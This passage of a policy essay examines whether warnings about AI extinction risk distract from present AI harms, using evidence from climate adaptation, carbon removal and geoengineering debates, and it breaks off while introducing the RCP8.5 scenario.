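# Distraction disputes in climate, nuclear and security policy as precedents for the AI risk debate

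## The distraction argument and what would count as evidence for it

A distraction argument is the claim that attention to one danger reduces what people do about another. Since 2023 it has been a common objection to warnings about existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who raise the objection fear that talk of a future catastrophe takes attention, money and lawmakers' time away from present AI harms such as bias, fraud, misinformation and surveillance.

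The distraction charge is older than the AI debate. Some climate campaigners feared that planning for a warmer world would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In 2005 American microbiologists protested that money for biodefense was hurting other research, and critics of global aid have said much the same about programs that fight a single disease. These disputes are useful now mainly because enough time has passed for several of them to have budgets, staffing records and repeated surveys that researchers can use to check whether the feared loss took place. This is harder to check for AI, because the dispute covers only a few years, in which nearly everything to do with AI was growing at once. The older cases are imperfect guides, since an agency moving detectives to a new squad is very different from a newspaper reader thinking about chatbots, but they do show how the claim can be measured.

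### The charge of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI scientists and company heads signed it. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial. The first is that doomsday talk feeds a race among nations to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

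Other critics describe different losses. That autumn, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued that prioritizing hypothetical existential harms shifts resources and legislative attention away from existing ones. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher on AI and labor, and the linguist Emily Bender accused corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios while wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care continued. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) makes a psychological version of the argument, that misinformation or a loss of privacy looks trivial next to human annihilation.

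*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in July 2023 by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, is the fullest statement of the distraction argument. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is also limited, and it clusters on a few issues because people take cues from one another about what to attend to. A "global priority" is by definition near the top of the list, so they conclude that making AI extinction one "necessarily" diverts attention and resources from work on privacy, cybersecurity, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They do not want research on existential risk to stop, but they object to ranking it so high, and this objection relies on their view that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely.

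The premises don't support the word "necessarily". If the total is fixed, a new priority must take from something, but the premises don't determine what. Richards and colleagues themselves list climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises among the likely losers, and whatever the new priority takes from those does not come from work on biased algorithms. So even with a fixed total, work on present AI harms could lose nothing.

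Swoboda and colleagues give the argument a formal shape, with two premises. The first premise is that discourse about existential AI risk has four effects:

- hype about AI and investment in it increase;
- technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation;
- AI corporations frame public discussion around future risks;
- political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.

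The second premise is that if the discourse has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today. The premises together imply that it does distract, so the question is whether they are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. The question of causation is easy to overlook. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment boom and the alarm about existential risk, so the two could have risen together without either causing the other.

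Their numbered premises do not mention scarcity. In their evaluation, however, they say that the step from the effects to the conclusion assumes attention and resources are zero-sum, so that whatever goes to future risks is taken from present harms. They doubt this assumption and judge the argument largely unsupported. Their version is also a rather different argument from the Noema version, though both go by the same name. Theirs is about who controls the conversation, whereas the Noema version is about limited attention and resources and would apply even if every participant were disinterested.

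Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, gave the best-known kind of reply. They argued that *Nature*'s editors seemed to assume, "absurdly", that people cannot worry about two things at once. This is a fair point about worry, but it does not answer Buolamwini's complaint, which was about money and legislation. A senator can worry about both extinction and facial recognition, but the committee still has only one hearing to allocate.

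### What a new danger can take away

A new concern can take at least five things away from an old one: attention, worry, support for policies, money, and the time of staff and officials. Researchers measure attention through news coverage, searches and posts. They measure worry and policy support through surveys, money through budgets and grant records, and staff time through personnel files or caseloads.

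Attention, concern and resources need not move together. A newspaper can stop covering climate change for six months while a five-year research grant continues. A person can stop thinking about a threat and still be just as worried when an interviewer brings it up. A director can move hundreds of staff by memo without any change in public opinion. Survey respondents can also support action on two dangers without giving anything up, but a government can spend each dollar only once, so their support is little evidence of what a finance ministry will do. Scholars of global health have the same difficulty. According to *The rise and fall of global health issues*, they judge an issue's standing by four separate indicators: pledges, policy changes, budget commitments and the coverage that programs achieve.

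In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication researcher Zhu (1992) made an early distinction between attention and money. Zhu divides the public agenda into five: those of interest groups, the media, the audience, individual policymakers, and policy itself. Capacity shrinks from one agenda to the next. Interest groups can raise many issues, but an American network newscast of the time had about 22 minutes, room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times carried about eight. Audience members who were asked in surveys to name as many important issues as they liked named no more than four or five on average. Individual policymakers allocate attention, under the same limits as everyone else, whereas the policy agenda concerns the allocation of resources, and Zhu thinks budgets measure it best.

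This rests on a sociological theory, the public arenas model, which Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk published in 1988. In this model, social problems compete for recognition in arenas such as the news media, and each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", the number of problems it can hold at once. *Junk News Bubbles* (Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues, 2020) quotes their two reasons for the limit, which are that prime space and prime time are scarce and that members of the public have only so much time, money and "surplus compassion" to spare for causes beyond their immediate concerns. As one problem rises, others decline. A problem's prominence does not track its severity, so it can vanish from public debate without having improved.

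According to *Mental Health Care Access Among Arab Immigrants in the United States*, the model also covers competition within a single subject, where several framings of one issue may compete for authority. This describes the AI dispute rather well, since extinction and discrimination are, among other things, rival answers to what the AI problem is. It also makes prediction harder, because rival framings may compete for the same hearing or may enlarge the subject they both belong to.

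The zero-sum result should be treated with some caution, because it can come from the way attention is measured. When Castaldo and colleagues turned the arenas model into equations, they divided each item's visibility by the sum of all visibilities. The shares therefore always add up to one, and any gain in one item's share has to come from the others. Zhu treats a change in public concern about an issue as the number of people it gains from other issues minus the number it loses to them, with coverage of each issue drawing people to it. Zhu tested this on the federal deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession of 1990–91, using polls that asked for the most important problem facing the country. That question makes issues compete by design, and a respondent who switches from the deficit to the war may be just as troubled by the deficit as before.

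Psychologists have two narrower hypotheses, which are about individuals and not directly about budgets. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) distinguish them in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*. The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so worrying more about one threat means worrying less about others. The finite pool of attention is the hypothesis that attending more to one threat means attending less to others. Either could be true without the other, and researchers later had a chance to test both during the COVID-19 pandemic.

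### Measuring displacement

Displacement is a fall in attention, support, money or staff for one concern, caused by another, compared with what the first would otherwise have had. The last part of the definition does most of the work. A comparison with last year's figure will not do, because the old concern might have grown or shrunk anyway. The displacement rate puts the loss in proportion to the newcomer's gain:

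d = (A0 − A1) / B

Here A0 is what the old concern would have received without the new one, A1 is what it did receive, and B is what the new concern received. A rate of 1 means full displacement and 0 means none. A negative rate means the old concern received more than it would have without the new one.

Suppose an agency has a budget of 100 for its ordinary work, which would have grown to 110 next year. It then receives 60 to deal with a new threat, and the budget for ordinary work falls to 90. The loss is 110 − 90 = 20, so d is 20/60, or one third. Comparing the two years directly would show a loss of only 10, half the true figure. Someone comparing shares would see ordinary work fall from 100% of the budget to 90 out of 150, or 60%, and might conclude that the new threat had taken two fifths of the funding for ordinary work.

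The table varies the example. Ordinary work starts at 100 and the new threat receives 60 in every row.

| Ordinary work would have had (A0) | It received (A1) | Its share of the total | Displacement rate (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 90 | 60% | 1/3 |
| 90 | 90 | 60% | 0 |
| 110 | 110 | 65% | 0 |
| 130 | 110 | 65% | 1/3 |
| 110 | 120 | 67% | −1/6 |

Ordinary work's share of the budget falls in every row, because it once had the whole budget and now has only part of it. This is true even in the last row, where ordinary work does better than it would have done alone. The first and second rows would look identical in the agency's accounts, as would the third and fourth, because the rows in each pair differ only in what ordinary work would have received without the new concern. In the fourth row, funding for ordinary work rose from 100 to 110, but a third of the new concern's money still came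 at its expense, so a rise in funding for the old concern does not by itself refute a distraction argument.

In the original example, 40 of the 60 did not come from ordinary work. Some or all of that 40 may be additional money, meaning funds that nobody would have given without the new threat. Or it may have come from a third program that the accounts leave out, so a low displacement rate against one concern does not show that the new program left the others unharmed. The absolute loss also depends on the new program's size, because it equals d times B. A rate of one tenth on a new program of 1,000 takes 100 from the old work, which is more than the 60 lost to full displacement by a program of 60.

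The formula suits money and staff, where A and B share a unit. It suits worry badly, because a point on a five-point scale of concern about terrorism is hardly the same as a point of concern about floods. For worry, researchers can usually report whether A1 fell short of A0, and by how much, but not a meaningful ratio. Nobody observes A0, so researchers have to estimate it from an earlier trend, from a comparable group that the new threat did not reach, or from an experiment that presents the new threat to only some participants.

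Social media data show some of this. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri et al., 2026) tracks reposts on Bluesky through four three-month windows around the outbreak of the Iran–US–Israel conflict on 28 February 2026. It distinguishes an absolute decline in attention to an older topic from a fall in its share alone, and both from a rise in attention to the old and new topics together. It also examines whose attention the new conflict received. Some users switched from other wars, while others had previously paid little attention to any war, a difference that total attention alone would not show. Only the switching takes attention from the older wars. The newly active users may be neglecting something else, or just spending more time online.

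A displacement rate also doesn't show whether the shift was a mistake. Even a rate of 1 may be justified if the new danger is the greater one. Richards and colleagues accept this logic for asteroid strikes, which they think rightly get little money because a major effort would divert resources from problems such as climate change. Critics of AI extinction warnings normally believe both that the warnings divert resources and that the danger receiving them is remote, but evidence on displacement bears only on the first belief.

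### How the loss could happen, and how it could turn into a gain

The simplest way for a new danger to draw resources away from older work is reassignment. A budget or workforce has a fixed size in the short run, so when managers move part of it to the new danger, the older work shrinks. This happens, for example, when a police agency moves criminal investigators to counterterrorism. The zero-sum assumption holds in such cases, at least until the next budget.

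A cheaper remedy can weaken support for a costlier one. Climate writers call this mitigation deterrence, or moral hazard. If people come to think that sea walls or some way of cooling the planet will protect them, they may stop pressing for cuts in emissions. This can happen even if there is no fixed pool of attention or money, and total spending on the problem could even rise. One of Hanna and Bender's complaints in Scientific American is similar. In the summer of 2023, AI executives made voluntary commitments to President Biden on the most significant AI risks, and Hanna and Bender call those commitments toothless. A promise about a theoretical apocalypse may well cost a company less than binding rules on the products it sells today.

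Partial success can also do damage. Public pressure often depends on a visible grievance, and a reform that removes only the visible part of a problem can end the pressure while the rest of the problem remains. A treaty that stops fallout from open-air nuclear tests but leaves the arsenals alone invites this suspicion. Alarm can also lead to despair. People who decide that catastrophe is certain may see no point in making any effort, and the alarm may then harm the cause it was meant to help.

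Only reassignment, in which attention moves from one issue to another, requires the total amount of attention to be fixed. Price and Connelly's reply can therefore at most rule out reassignment, because a public with unlimited capacity for worry could still settle for an easy remedy, relax after a partial success, or give up. For the same reason, critics cannot establish any of those three effects by pointing out that attention is finite.

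Spillover occurs when attention or money given to one concern benefits another, and it can happen in several ways. New people and additional money may enter the field. Alarm about the dramatic danger may bring an audience to the whole subject, and Richards and colleagues concede that talk of rogue superintelligence could at least draw policymakers and the public to AI safety. The two dangers may share a remedy. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023) that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. One problem may also make the other worse. Price and Connelly suggest that if addictive algorithms are feeding a mental health crisis, every other threat becomes harder to handle, which gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about the algorithms.

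Richards and colleagues claim that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that the converse is not true. Finite attention cannot explain this asymmetry, because an hour that a regulator spends on biased hiring software is equally an hour not spent on extinction risk. If the asymmetry exists, it must come from the remedies, with work on present harms also protecting against later ones while work on extinction does little for anybody now. Some of their examples do concern remedies, such as limits on the open release of AI models. These limits might make sense against a system that could escape human control, but might also hamper efforts to increase transparency or prevent monopoly. That would be a real drawback, but it comes from a conflict between rules, which a bigger budget would not remove. Swoboda and colleagues allow for a similar conflict over cleaning bias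 and toxicity out of training data, which is an obvious priority on some views of current risk but may be ineffective on some views of existential risk.

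## The taboo on climate adaptation and the later fear of geoengineering

Climate policy has two main tasks. Mitigation means cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that cause warming. Adaptation means reducing the damage that warming does, for example by building sea walls or growing crops that survive drought. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, many environmentalists avoided talking about adaptation because they feared it would weaken the case for mitigation.

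### How adaptation became suspect

In the 1980s adaptation was an ordinary part of climate policy discussions, but it lost that standing once governments began to negotiate over emissions. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992) Al Gore, then a US senator, called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything a kind of laziness. The UN climate convention of the same year and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 were mainly about emissions and gave adaptation a marginal place, as a local fallback if the larger plans failed. In Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation*, Richard Klein, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, recalls that people thought adaptation meant giving up on cutting emissions and that the subject was "politically incorrect".

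In February 2007 four science policy scholars, Roger Pielke Jr., Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz, published "Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation" in *Nature*. ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming* summarizes their case. They compared advocates of emission cuts to religious conservatives who oppose sex education because they think it encourages sex. They also objected to defining adaptation as the cost of failed mitigation, which makes spending on it an admission of defeat, although storms and droughts already harm people in poor countries. For 15 years or more, they wrote, the international regime had devoted enormous resources to mitigation while playing down adaptation.

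Gore changed his mind the following year. He told The Economist that he used to think adaptation "subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Pielke (2008) welcomed the change in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* and quoted the magazine's summary of the older view, that adaptation was like putting out a fire on the Titanic when the main thing was to change course. The UN's Adaptation Fund began work in 2009. By 2011, according to Pacific Standard, attention was shifting to the once forbidden subject.

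The old suspicion of adaptation had some basis. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025), in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation*, cite an analysis of blog posts from climate-skeptical think tanks in the United States and Germany. The posts repeatedly argued that adaptation should come before mitigation because it avoids mitigation's economic costs. Republican governors in Florida and Texas have also paid for large protective works without acknowledging any need to address climate change. These examples show that opponents of emission cuts offer adaptation as an alternative, but not whether hearing about adaptation turns anyone else against the cuts.

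This dispute involves two opposite distraction arguments. Gore used to think that attention to adaptation reduces mitigation. Pielke and his co-authors believed that attention to mitigation, reinforced by a taboo, had reduced adaptation. Refuting Gore would not prove them right. Even if attention to adaptation does not reduce mitigation, the taboo might have had very little effect on adaptation if governments would have neglected it anyway.

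### Experiments on support for emission cuts

*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) tested psychologists' two rival predictions about what happens when people learn about adaptation. Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when a remedy makes them less harmful, as when a driver with a seat belt drives faster. If it applies to climate change, people who hear about sea walls will care less about emissions. Risk salience predicts the opposite, that hearing about sea walls will remind people that the sea is rising and make them more willing to prevent it.

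In the first of two experiments by Carrico and colleagues, participants read a news article that presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher political priority than moderates who read the other versions, and were more supportive of subsidizing the technology. The second experiment did not replicate these results. In neither experiment did the researchers find any sign that adaptation reduced support for mitigation. Support for the subsidy is a slightly odd measure of support for mitigation, because the drought version presented the technology as a form of adaptation. The higher priority for climate change is better evidence of a spillover, but it appeared in only one political group in one of the two experiments.

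A British experiment in summer 2014 used a wider range of measures. Its 800 participants read a short text about either mitigation or adaptation, presented as a job for either individuals or the government. On average, support for emission cuts was about the same after either text. But people who started with little concern about climate change were more convinced that it was real, and more supportive of mitigation, if they had read about adaptation. Highly concerned people tended to respond better to the mitigation text. These differences were weak compared with the effect of prior concern. Every participant read a text, so the experiment could not show how either kind compared with no text.

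Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, showed 2,000 American respondents an invented newspaper article about a proposed gasoline tax. The control group read that failure to cut emissions could be catastrophic, and the other groups read about the possible costs of adapting. Reading about these costs slightly increased support for the tax, and more specific information increased it more. This only partly answers Gore's old worry that adaptation would look like an easy way out, because describing its costs makes it look difficult. Readers of an article about cheap and effective sea walls might have reacted quite differently.

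The strongest result in favor of spillover comes from *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti 2025), a survey of 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers in early 2023. The survey was about cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. One group watched a short video presenting cover crops as a way to mitigate climate change, a second watched one presenting them as a way to adapt to it, and a control group saw no video. The researchers then asked about a national agreement to cut emissions from farming. Among the 369 growers who gave complete answers, 54% of the control group favored the agreement, compared with 66% of the mitigation group and 75% of the adaptation group. Only the adaptation group differed significantly from the control group. The average difference was a little under half a point on a seven-point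 scale, and it came mainly from farmers who already viewed the policy fairly favorably.

Byfuglien and colleagues also looked up which farmers applied that autumn for Norway's subsidy for planting cover crops. The application rates were almost identical, at 15.4% in the control group, 16.8% after the mitigation video and 15.6% after the adaptation video. About half of the respondents had said in the survey that they intended to apply. If stated support can rise without changing behavior, it might also fall without changing it, and most of the evidence on this question consists of stated support.

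American Republicans are on the whole skeptical of emission cuts, so a trade-off between support for adaptation and support for mitigation might be expected to appear among them. Bayes and colleagues surveyed 1,516 Republicans in December 2024 and found average support of 4.41 for adaptation policies and 4.18 for mitigation policies on a seven-point scale. All respondents answered the same questions about adapting to extreme weather, but for half of them the questions included a phrase attributing the weather to human-induced climate change. The phrase reduced support for adaptation policies from 4.59 to 4.23, with most of the drop among people who identified strongly with the party. Support for mitigation policies hardly changed (4.18 in one half and 4.17 in the other).

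In the survey by Bayes and colleagues, the wording of adaptation questions did not affect Republicans' views of mitigation. But everyone answered questions about adaptation first, so the survey could not test whether thinking about adaptation at all reduces support for mitigation. Bayes and colleagues do recognize that Republicans are most likely to support adaptation when it is presented as protection against bad weather, with no mention of climate change, and that a politician who presents it that way does nothing for the case for cutting emissions and may weaken it.

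These experiments give little support to the fear that mentioning adaptation turns people against mitigation. The evidence that it improves their attitudes to mitigation is less consistent. Byfuglien and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Urban and colleagues that reported five experiments in four countries. Thinking about adaptation beforehand improved attitudes to mitigation in only two of the five. All of these experiments measured opinions minutes after a single message, whereas environmentalists in the 1990s were worried about the effect of years of political argument.

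### When people have to choose

In all these experiments a participant could support both adaptation and mitigation without trading one off against the other. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, required a trade-off. In November 2023 they gave each of 2,182 people in Germany 10 euros, all of which had to be divided between mitigation projects in various countries and adaptation projects in Germany. The researchers paid out a random tenth of the allocations to real projects, and told participants so in advance.

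Before deciding, most participants read about heatwaves, floods and droughts. The text described either Germany in the current decade or the whole world up to 2100, and predicted either slight or drastic increases. The table gives the average amount allocated to mitigation.

| Subject of the text | Slight increase | Drastic increase |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, this decade | €5.77 | €5.33 |
| The world, up to 2100 | €5.51 | €5.87 |

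A more alarming text about Germany shifted about 43 cents from mitigation to adaptation. A more alarming text about the world shifted about 36 cents from adaptation to mitigation, though this effect was weaker when participants who failed an attention check were excluded. Heckenhahn and colleagues explain that people think of remedies that match the danger, so local damage in the near future brings to mind local measures that work quickly, while global damage over a century brings to mind emission cuts. They conclude that campaigners who stress local damage to win support for mitigation may be pushing people towards adaptation.

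This result is compatible with the Norwegian experiment, where the adaptation video made farmers more concerned about local effects and more supportive of emission cuts. When people must divide a fixed sum, the share for mitigation can fall even if support for it rises, because support for adaptation may rise more. Suppose someone would willingly give €4 to mitigation and €3 to adaptation, and would raise these amounts to €5 and €6 after reading about floods in Germany. If this person had to divide exactly €10 in the same proportions, the amount for mitigation would fall from about €5.70 to about €4.50. The design fixes the displacement rate at 1, since each additional euro for adaptation means one less for mitigation. The experiment therefore measures priorities and cannot show whether concern about adaptation reduces willingness to pay for mitigation.

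The experiment is still relevant, because a ministry with a fixed climate budget faces much the same choice as the German participants. The comparison is weaker if alarm about floods also enlarges the ministry's budget, since the experiment held the budget at 10 euros. The experiment varied the danger people read about, but every participant received a description of both adaptation and the other remedy. It therefore provides little evidence about the taboo itself, but it does show which way money would probably move if local damage became more vivid and the total stayed the same.

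### What the finance record shows about the taboo

Pielke and his co-authors complained about money and institutions, so opinion surveys cannot test their claim. The annual Adaptation Gap Report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the international public finance that developing countries receive for adaptation with what they need. According to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026), the latest edition puts the amount they received in 2024 at between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion, about $1 billion more than the year before. UNEP estimates that they will need roughly $305 billion a year by 2035, about ten times the 2024 amount. That estimate excludes the private sector's own needs, which could double it.

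At the COP30 climate summit in Brazil in 2025, governments called for "efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035", but the baseline is unclear, as Política por Inteiro's *Where did COP 30 leave us on adaptation finance?* (2026) points out. Negotiators removed the 2025 baseline that appeared in an earlier draft, according to Carbon Brief's *Why COP30's tripling adaptation finance target is less ambitious than it seems*. Some analysts think the goal means tripling the $40 billion a year that developed countries promised in Glasgow in 2021. UNEP calculates that tripling would produce $85–120 billion a year, or 20–29% of the need after inflation. A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, governments failed to decide on a proposed $120 billion target, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports.

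This is a huge shortfall, but it does not show how much funding adaptation lost because of the taboo. Adaptation might have been short of money anyway, as mitigation is, and nobody blames a taboo for mitigation's shortfall. If adaptation would have received $40 billion a year without the taboo, the loss would be about $10 billion, a small part of the gap of some $275 billion. The $40 billion is only a supposition, and the size of the gap does not help in choosing a better figure.

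Some causes of the gap would exist even if environmentalists had supported adaptation from the start. Cutting a ton of carbon dioxide emissions in Kenya reduces warming everywhere, including in the country that paid for it, whereas a flood barrier in Kenya protects Kenyans. Heckenhahn and colleagues describe mitigation as a global public good and national adaptation as a club good, whose benefits stay inside the country. Rich countries therefore have a strong selfish reason to adapt at home but a weak one to pay for adaptation abroad, while many of the countries most in need can't afford much themselves.

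Private investors have even less reason to fill the gap, because a storm warning system, unlike a solar farm, usually produces nothing they can sell. South Africa's Mail & Guardian reports a UNEP estimate that private finance for adaptation is about $5 billion a year, and that policies to reduce investors' risk might raise it to $50 billion. Finance between developing countries has grown faster, though from a low base. It rose from $3.8 billion in 2019 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to Xinhua's *UNEP urges increase in adaptation financing as climate risks intensify* (2026).

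The timing also counts against the taboo as the main explanation. People involved say it was weakening between 2007 and 2011. Eco-Business' *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* notes that in 2023, more than a decade later, developed countries' adaptation finance for developing countries fell even though their total climate finance rose. Adaptation still makes up only about a third of climate finance. If disapproval had been the main obstacle, its disappearance should have made more difference. Part of the taboo's effect may have lasted, however, because agencies and funds that start 15 years late have less experience and fewer projects ready.

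In 2008 Pielke predicted a more lasting problem, that adaptation would remain a poorly funded niche as long as governments treated it as a cost of failing to cut emissions. Most adaptation is also ordinary development, since a well-built drain helps with any flood, whether or not climate change caused it. When funding is tied to climate change, officials have to separate the two, and negotiators at the 2010 Cancún summit were still discussing how to tell adaptation funds from development funds. Adaptation funding has been low since then, as Pielke predicted, but anyone who expected donors to act in their own interest would have predicted the same.

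Mitigation can also hold up adaptation through bargaining alone, without any taboo. The COP31 presidency proposed the Antalya pact, a general agreement that covered many subjects and needed consensus. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame its failure on the European Union's demand for a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, and side with the developing countries that would have accepted the pact. Carbon Brief reports that the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations also rejected it, and that the text had no clear language on fossil fuels or on increasing climate finance. Adaptation probably lost little, because even the pact's defenders thought it weak on the tripling goal. But when subjects are negotiated as a package, a dispute over one can stop progress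 on another even when everyone agrees that both are important.

The taboo probably explains part of adaptation's late start but rather little of the present gap. Environmentalists did discourage the subject for years because of a fear that later experiments did not support, and the four authors were right to complain. But even without the taboo, donors would have had weak reasons to pay for other countries' flood defenses.

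### Carbon removal and solar geoengineering

Scientists and campaigners later raised the same fear about two other remedies, carbon removal and solar geoengineering. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air by planting forests, burning plants for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide, or filtering it out with machines. Solar geoengineering means reflecting a little sunlight back into space, usually by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. When the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen called for research on solar geoengineering in a 2006 essay, some colleagues thought that even publishing the essay was irresponsible.

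Mitigation deterrence, in which the prospect of another response to climate change weakens efforts to cut emissions, is more plausible for carbon removal and solar geoengineering than for adaptation. An adaptation measure such as a sea wall protects one stretch of coast from one kind of damage. Carbon removal and solar geoengineering are meant to limit the warming itself, so people could more reasonably regard them as substitutes for cutting emissions.

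In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017) found some evidence that learning about carbon removal can indirectly reduce support for mitigation. They gave 984 American adults information about different kinds of carbon removal. People who read about carbon removal in general, about burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, or about machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air saw climate change as less of a threat, which was associated with less support for mitigation policies. The pattern was stronger among conservatives. Reading about reforestation did not have this indirect effect, and it directly increased conservatives' support for mitigation.

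This is the clearest case of risk compensation in any of these experiments, but the effect is indirect. Reading about carbon removal made people feel less threatened, and people who felt less threatened supported climate policies less. That is a weaker result than a fall in overall support, and in some groups a direct gain in support partly offset the indirect loss. The second step is also less certain than the first, because the researchers randomly assigned who read about carbon removal but not who felt threatened. People who feel less threatened may oppose climate policies for other reasons.

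The best test of individual behavior found no evidence that learning about solar geoengineering makes people less willing to act on climate change. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo ran an experiment with 2,284 Americans. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about climate change in general, and a third about an unrelated topic. Participants could then donate money they had earned in the study to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. They also stated whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to reduce their own emissions. Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on any of these measures. A null result can mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. They concluded that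 an effect large enough to matter was unlikely.

The prospect of geoengineering can even increase mitigation in group games. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (2023), Todd Cherry and colleagues had groups of players share the cost of preventing climate damage, and mitigation rose when solar geoengineering became possible. One plausible reason is that players disliked the thought of someone else using it. A game published in 2022 by Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline made one player in each group the policymaker, who could use geoengineering, while the others decided how much to contribute to mitigation. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used it, but policymakers expected them to stop and so held back from using it, which left everyone worse off. The game reproduced the adaptation taboo on a small scale, with the fear of mitigation deterrence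 causing harm although no deterrence occurred.

### Models, targets and companies

Critics of carbon removal make a good objection, that these experiments study the wrong people. Officials and companies decide how fast a country closes its coal plants, partly on the basis of computer models and official targets. Hardly any ordinary citizens make such decisions, so officials and companies can put off emission cuts without any change in public opinion.

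A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can add to the air before warming passes a chosen limit. Suppose the budget is 500 billion tons. Without carbon removal, total emissions have to stay below 500 billion. If modelers assume that machines and plantations will remove 200 billion tons later in the century, emissions can reach 700 billion and the modeled warming still stays within the limit. Models designed to find the cheapest path tend to rely heavily on removal because they discount future costs, which makes removing carbon in 2070 look cheaper than closing a power station now. If emissions reach 700 billion tons and only 50 billion are removed, the world exceeds the budget by 150 billion tons.

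In such a model, every ton of expected removal permits another ton of emissions, so the displacement rate is 1 by construction, as it was in the German experiment. A net-zero target works the same way because it counts only the difference between emissions and removals. A company can promise net zero by 2050, plan to buy removals in the 2040s, and keep building gas plants today, even if everyone involved is as worried about the climate as before.

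In *Is carbon removal delaying emission reductions?* (2023), Wim Carton and colleagues reviewed the research on mitigation deterrence, the possibility that the prospect of carbon removal delays emission cuts. They found that scholars widely recognize the effect in modeled pathways but disagree about whether it happens in the real world, largely because they use different methods. Researchers who study individuals usually find little deterrence, whereas those who study political and economic structures see a serious risk. Carton and colleagues favor the second approach because they think studies of individuals leave out the political and economic setting in which carbon removal is being developed. They also want a broader view of what counts as evidence of delay.

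They are right about where the decisions are made, but a broader view of evidence makes it easier to find displacement where there is none. An oil company that invests in carbon removal and keeps drilling fits the theory, but it might have kept drilling anyway. Likewise, without carbon removal in the models, governments might have cut emissions faster, or they might have decided that their temperature targets were out of reach and dropped them. The model shows that future removals make room for present emissions, but not what a government would have done without that room. Some removal is also reasonable, since emissions from farming and aviation are very hard to eliminate, and replacing cuts with removals does harm mainly if the removals never happen.

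As a remedy, Duncan McLaren and colleagues proposed in 2019 that governments set separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon. If removals then fell short, the promised cuts would still stand, and a government that wanted to replace cuts with removals would have to change its target in public.

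## The RCP8.5 scenario and climate doomism

Environmentalists who avoided the subject of adaptation feared that discussing it would make climate change look too manageable. Climate scientists have also argued about whether the worst outcomes receive too much attention. Much of this argument concerned RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions that modelers published in 2011 and retired in 2026. Critics said it drew research and planning away from more likely futures, while other scientists complained that research was neglecting catastrophe. A related fear is that frightening messages cause doomism, the belief that it is too late to act.

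### What RCP8.5 assumed

An emissions scenario describes how much greenhouse gas people would emit over the coming decades under a consistent set of assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy. Climate models then calculate the resulting warming. Designers do not present a scenario as a forecast, and they usually publish several that cannot all come true.

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". The number that follows is the radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square meter, which measures how far human emissions have upset the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. People sometimes mistake the number for a temperature. The original set had four pathways, numbered 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5.

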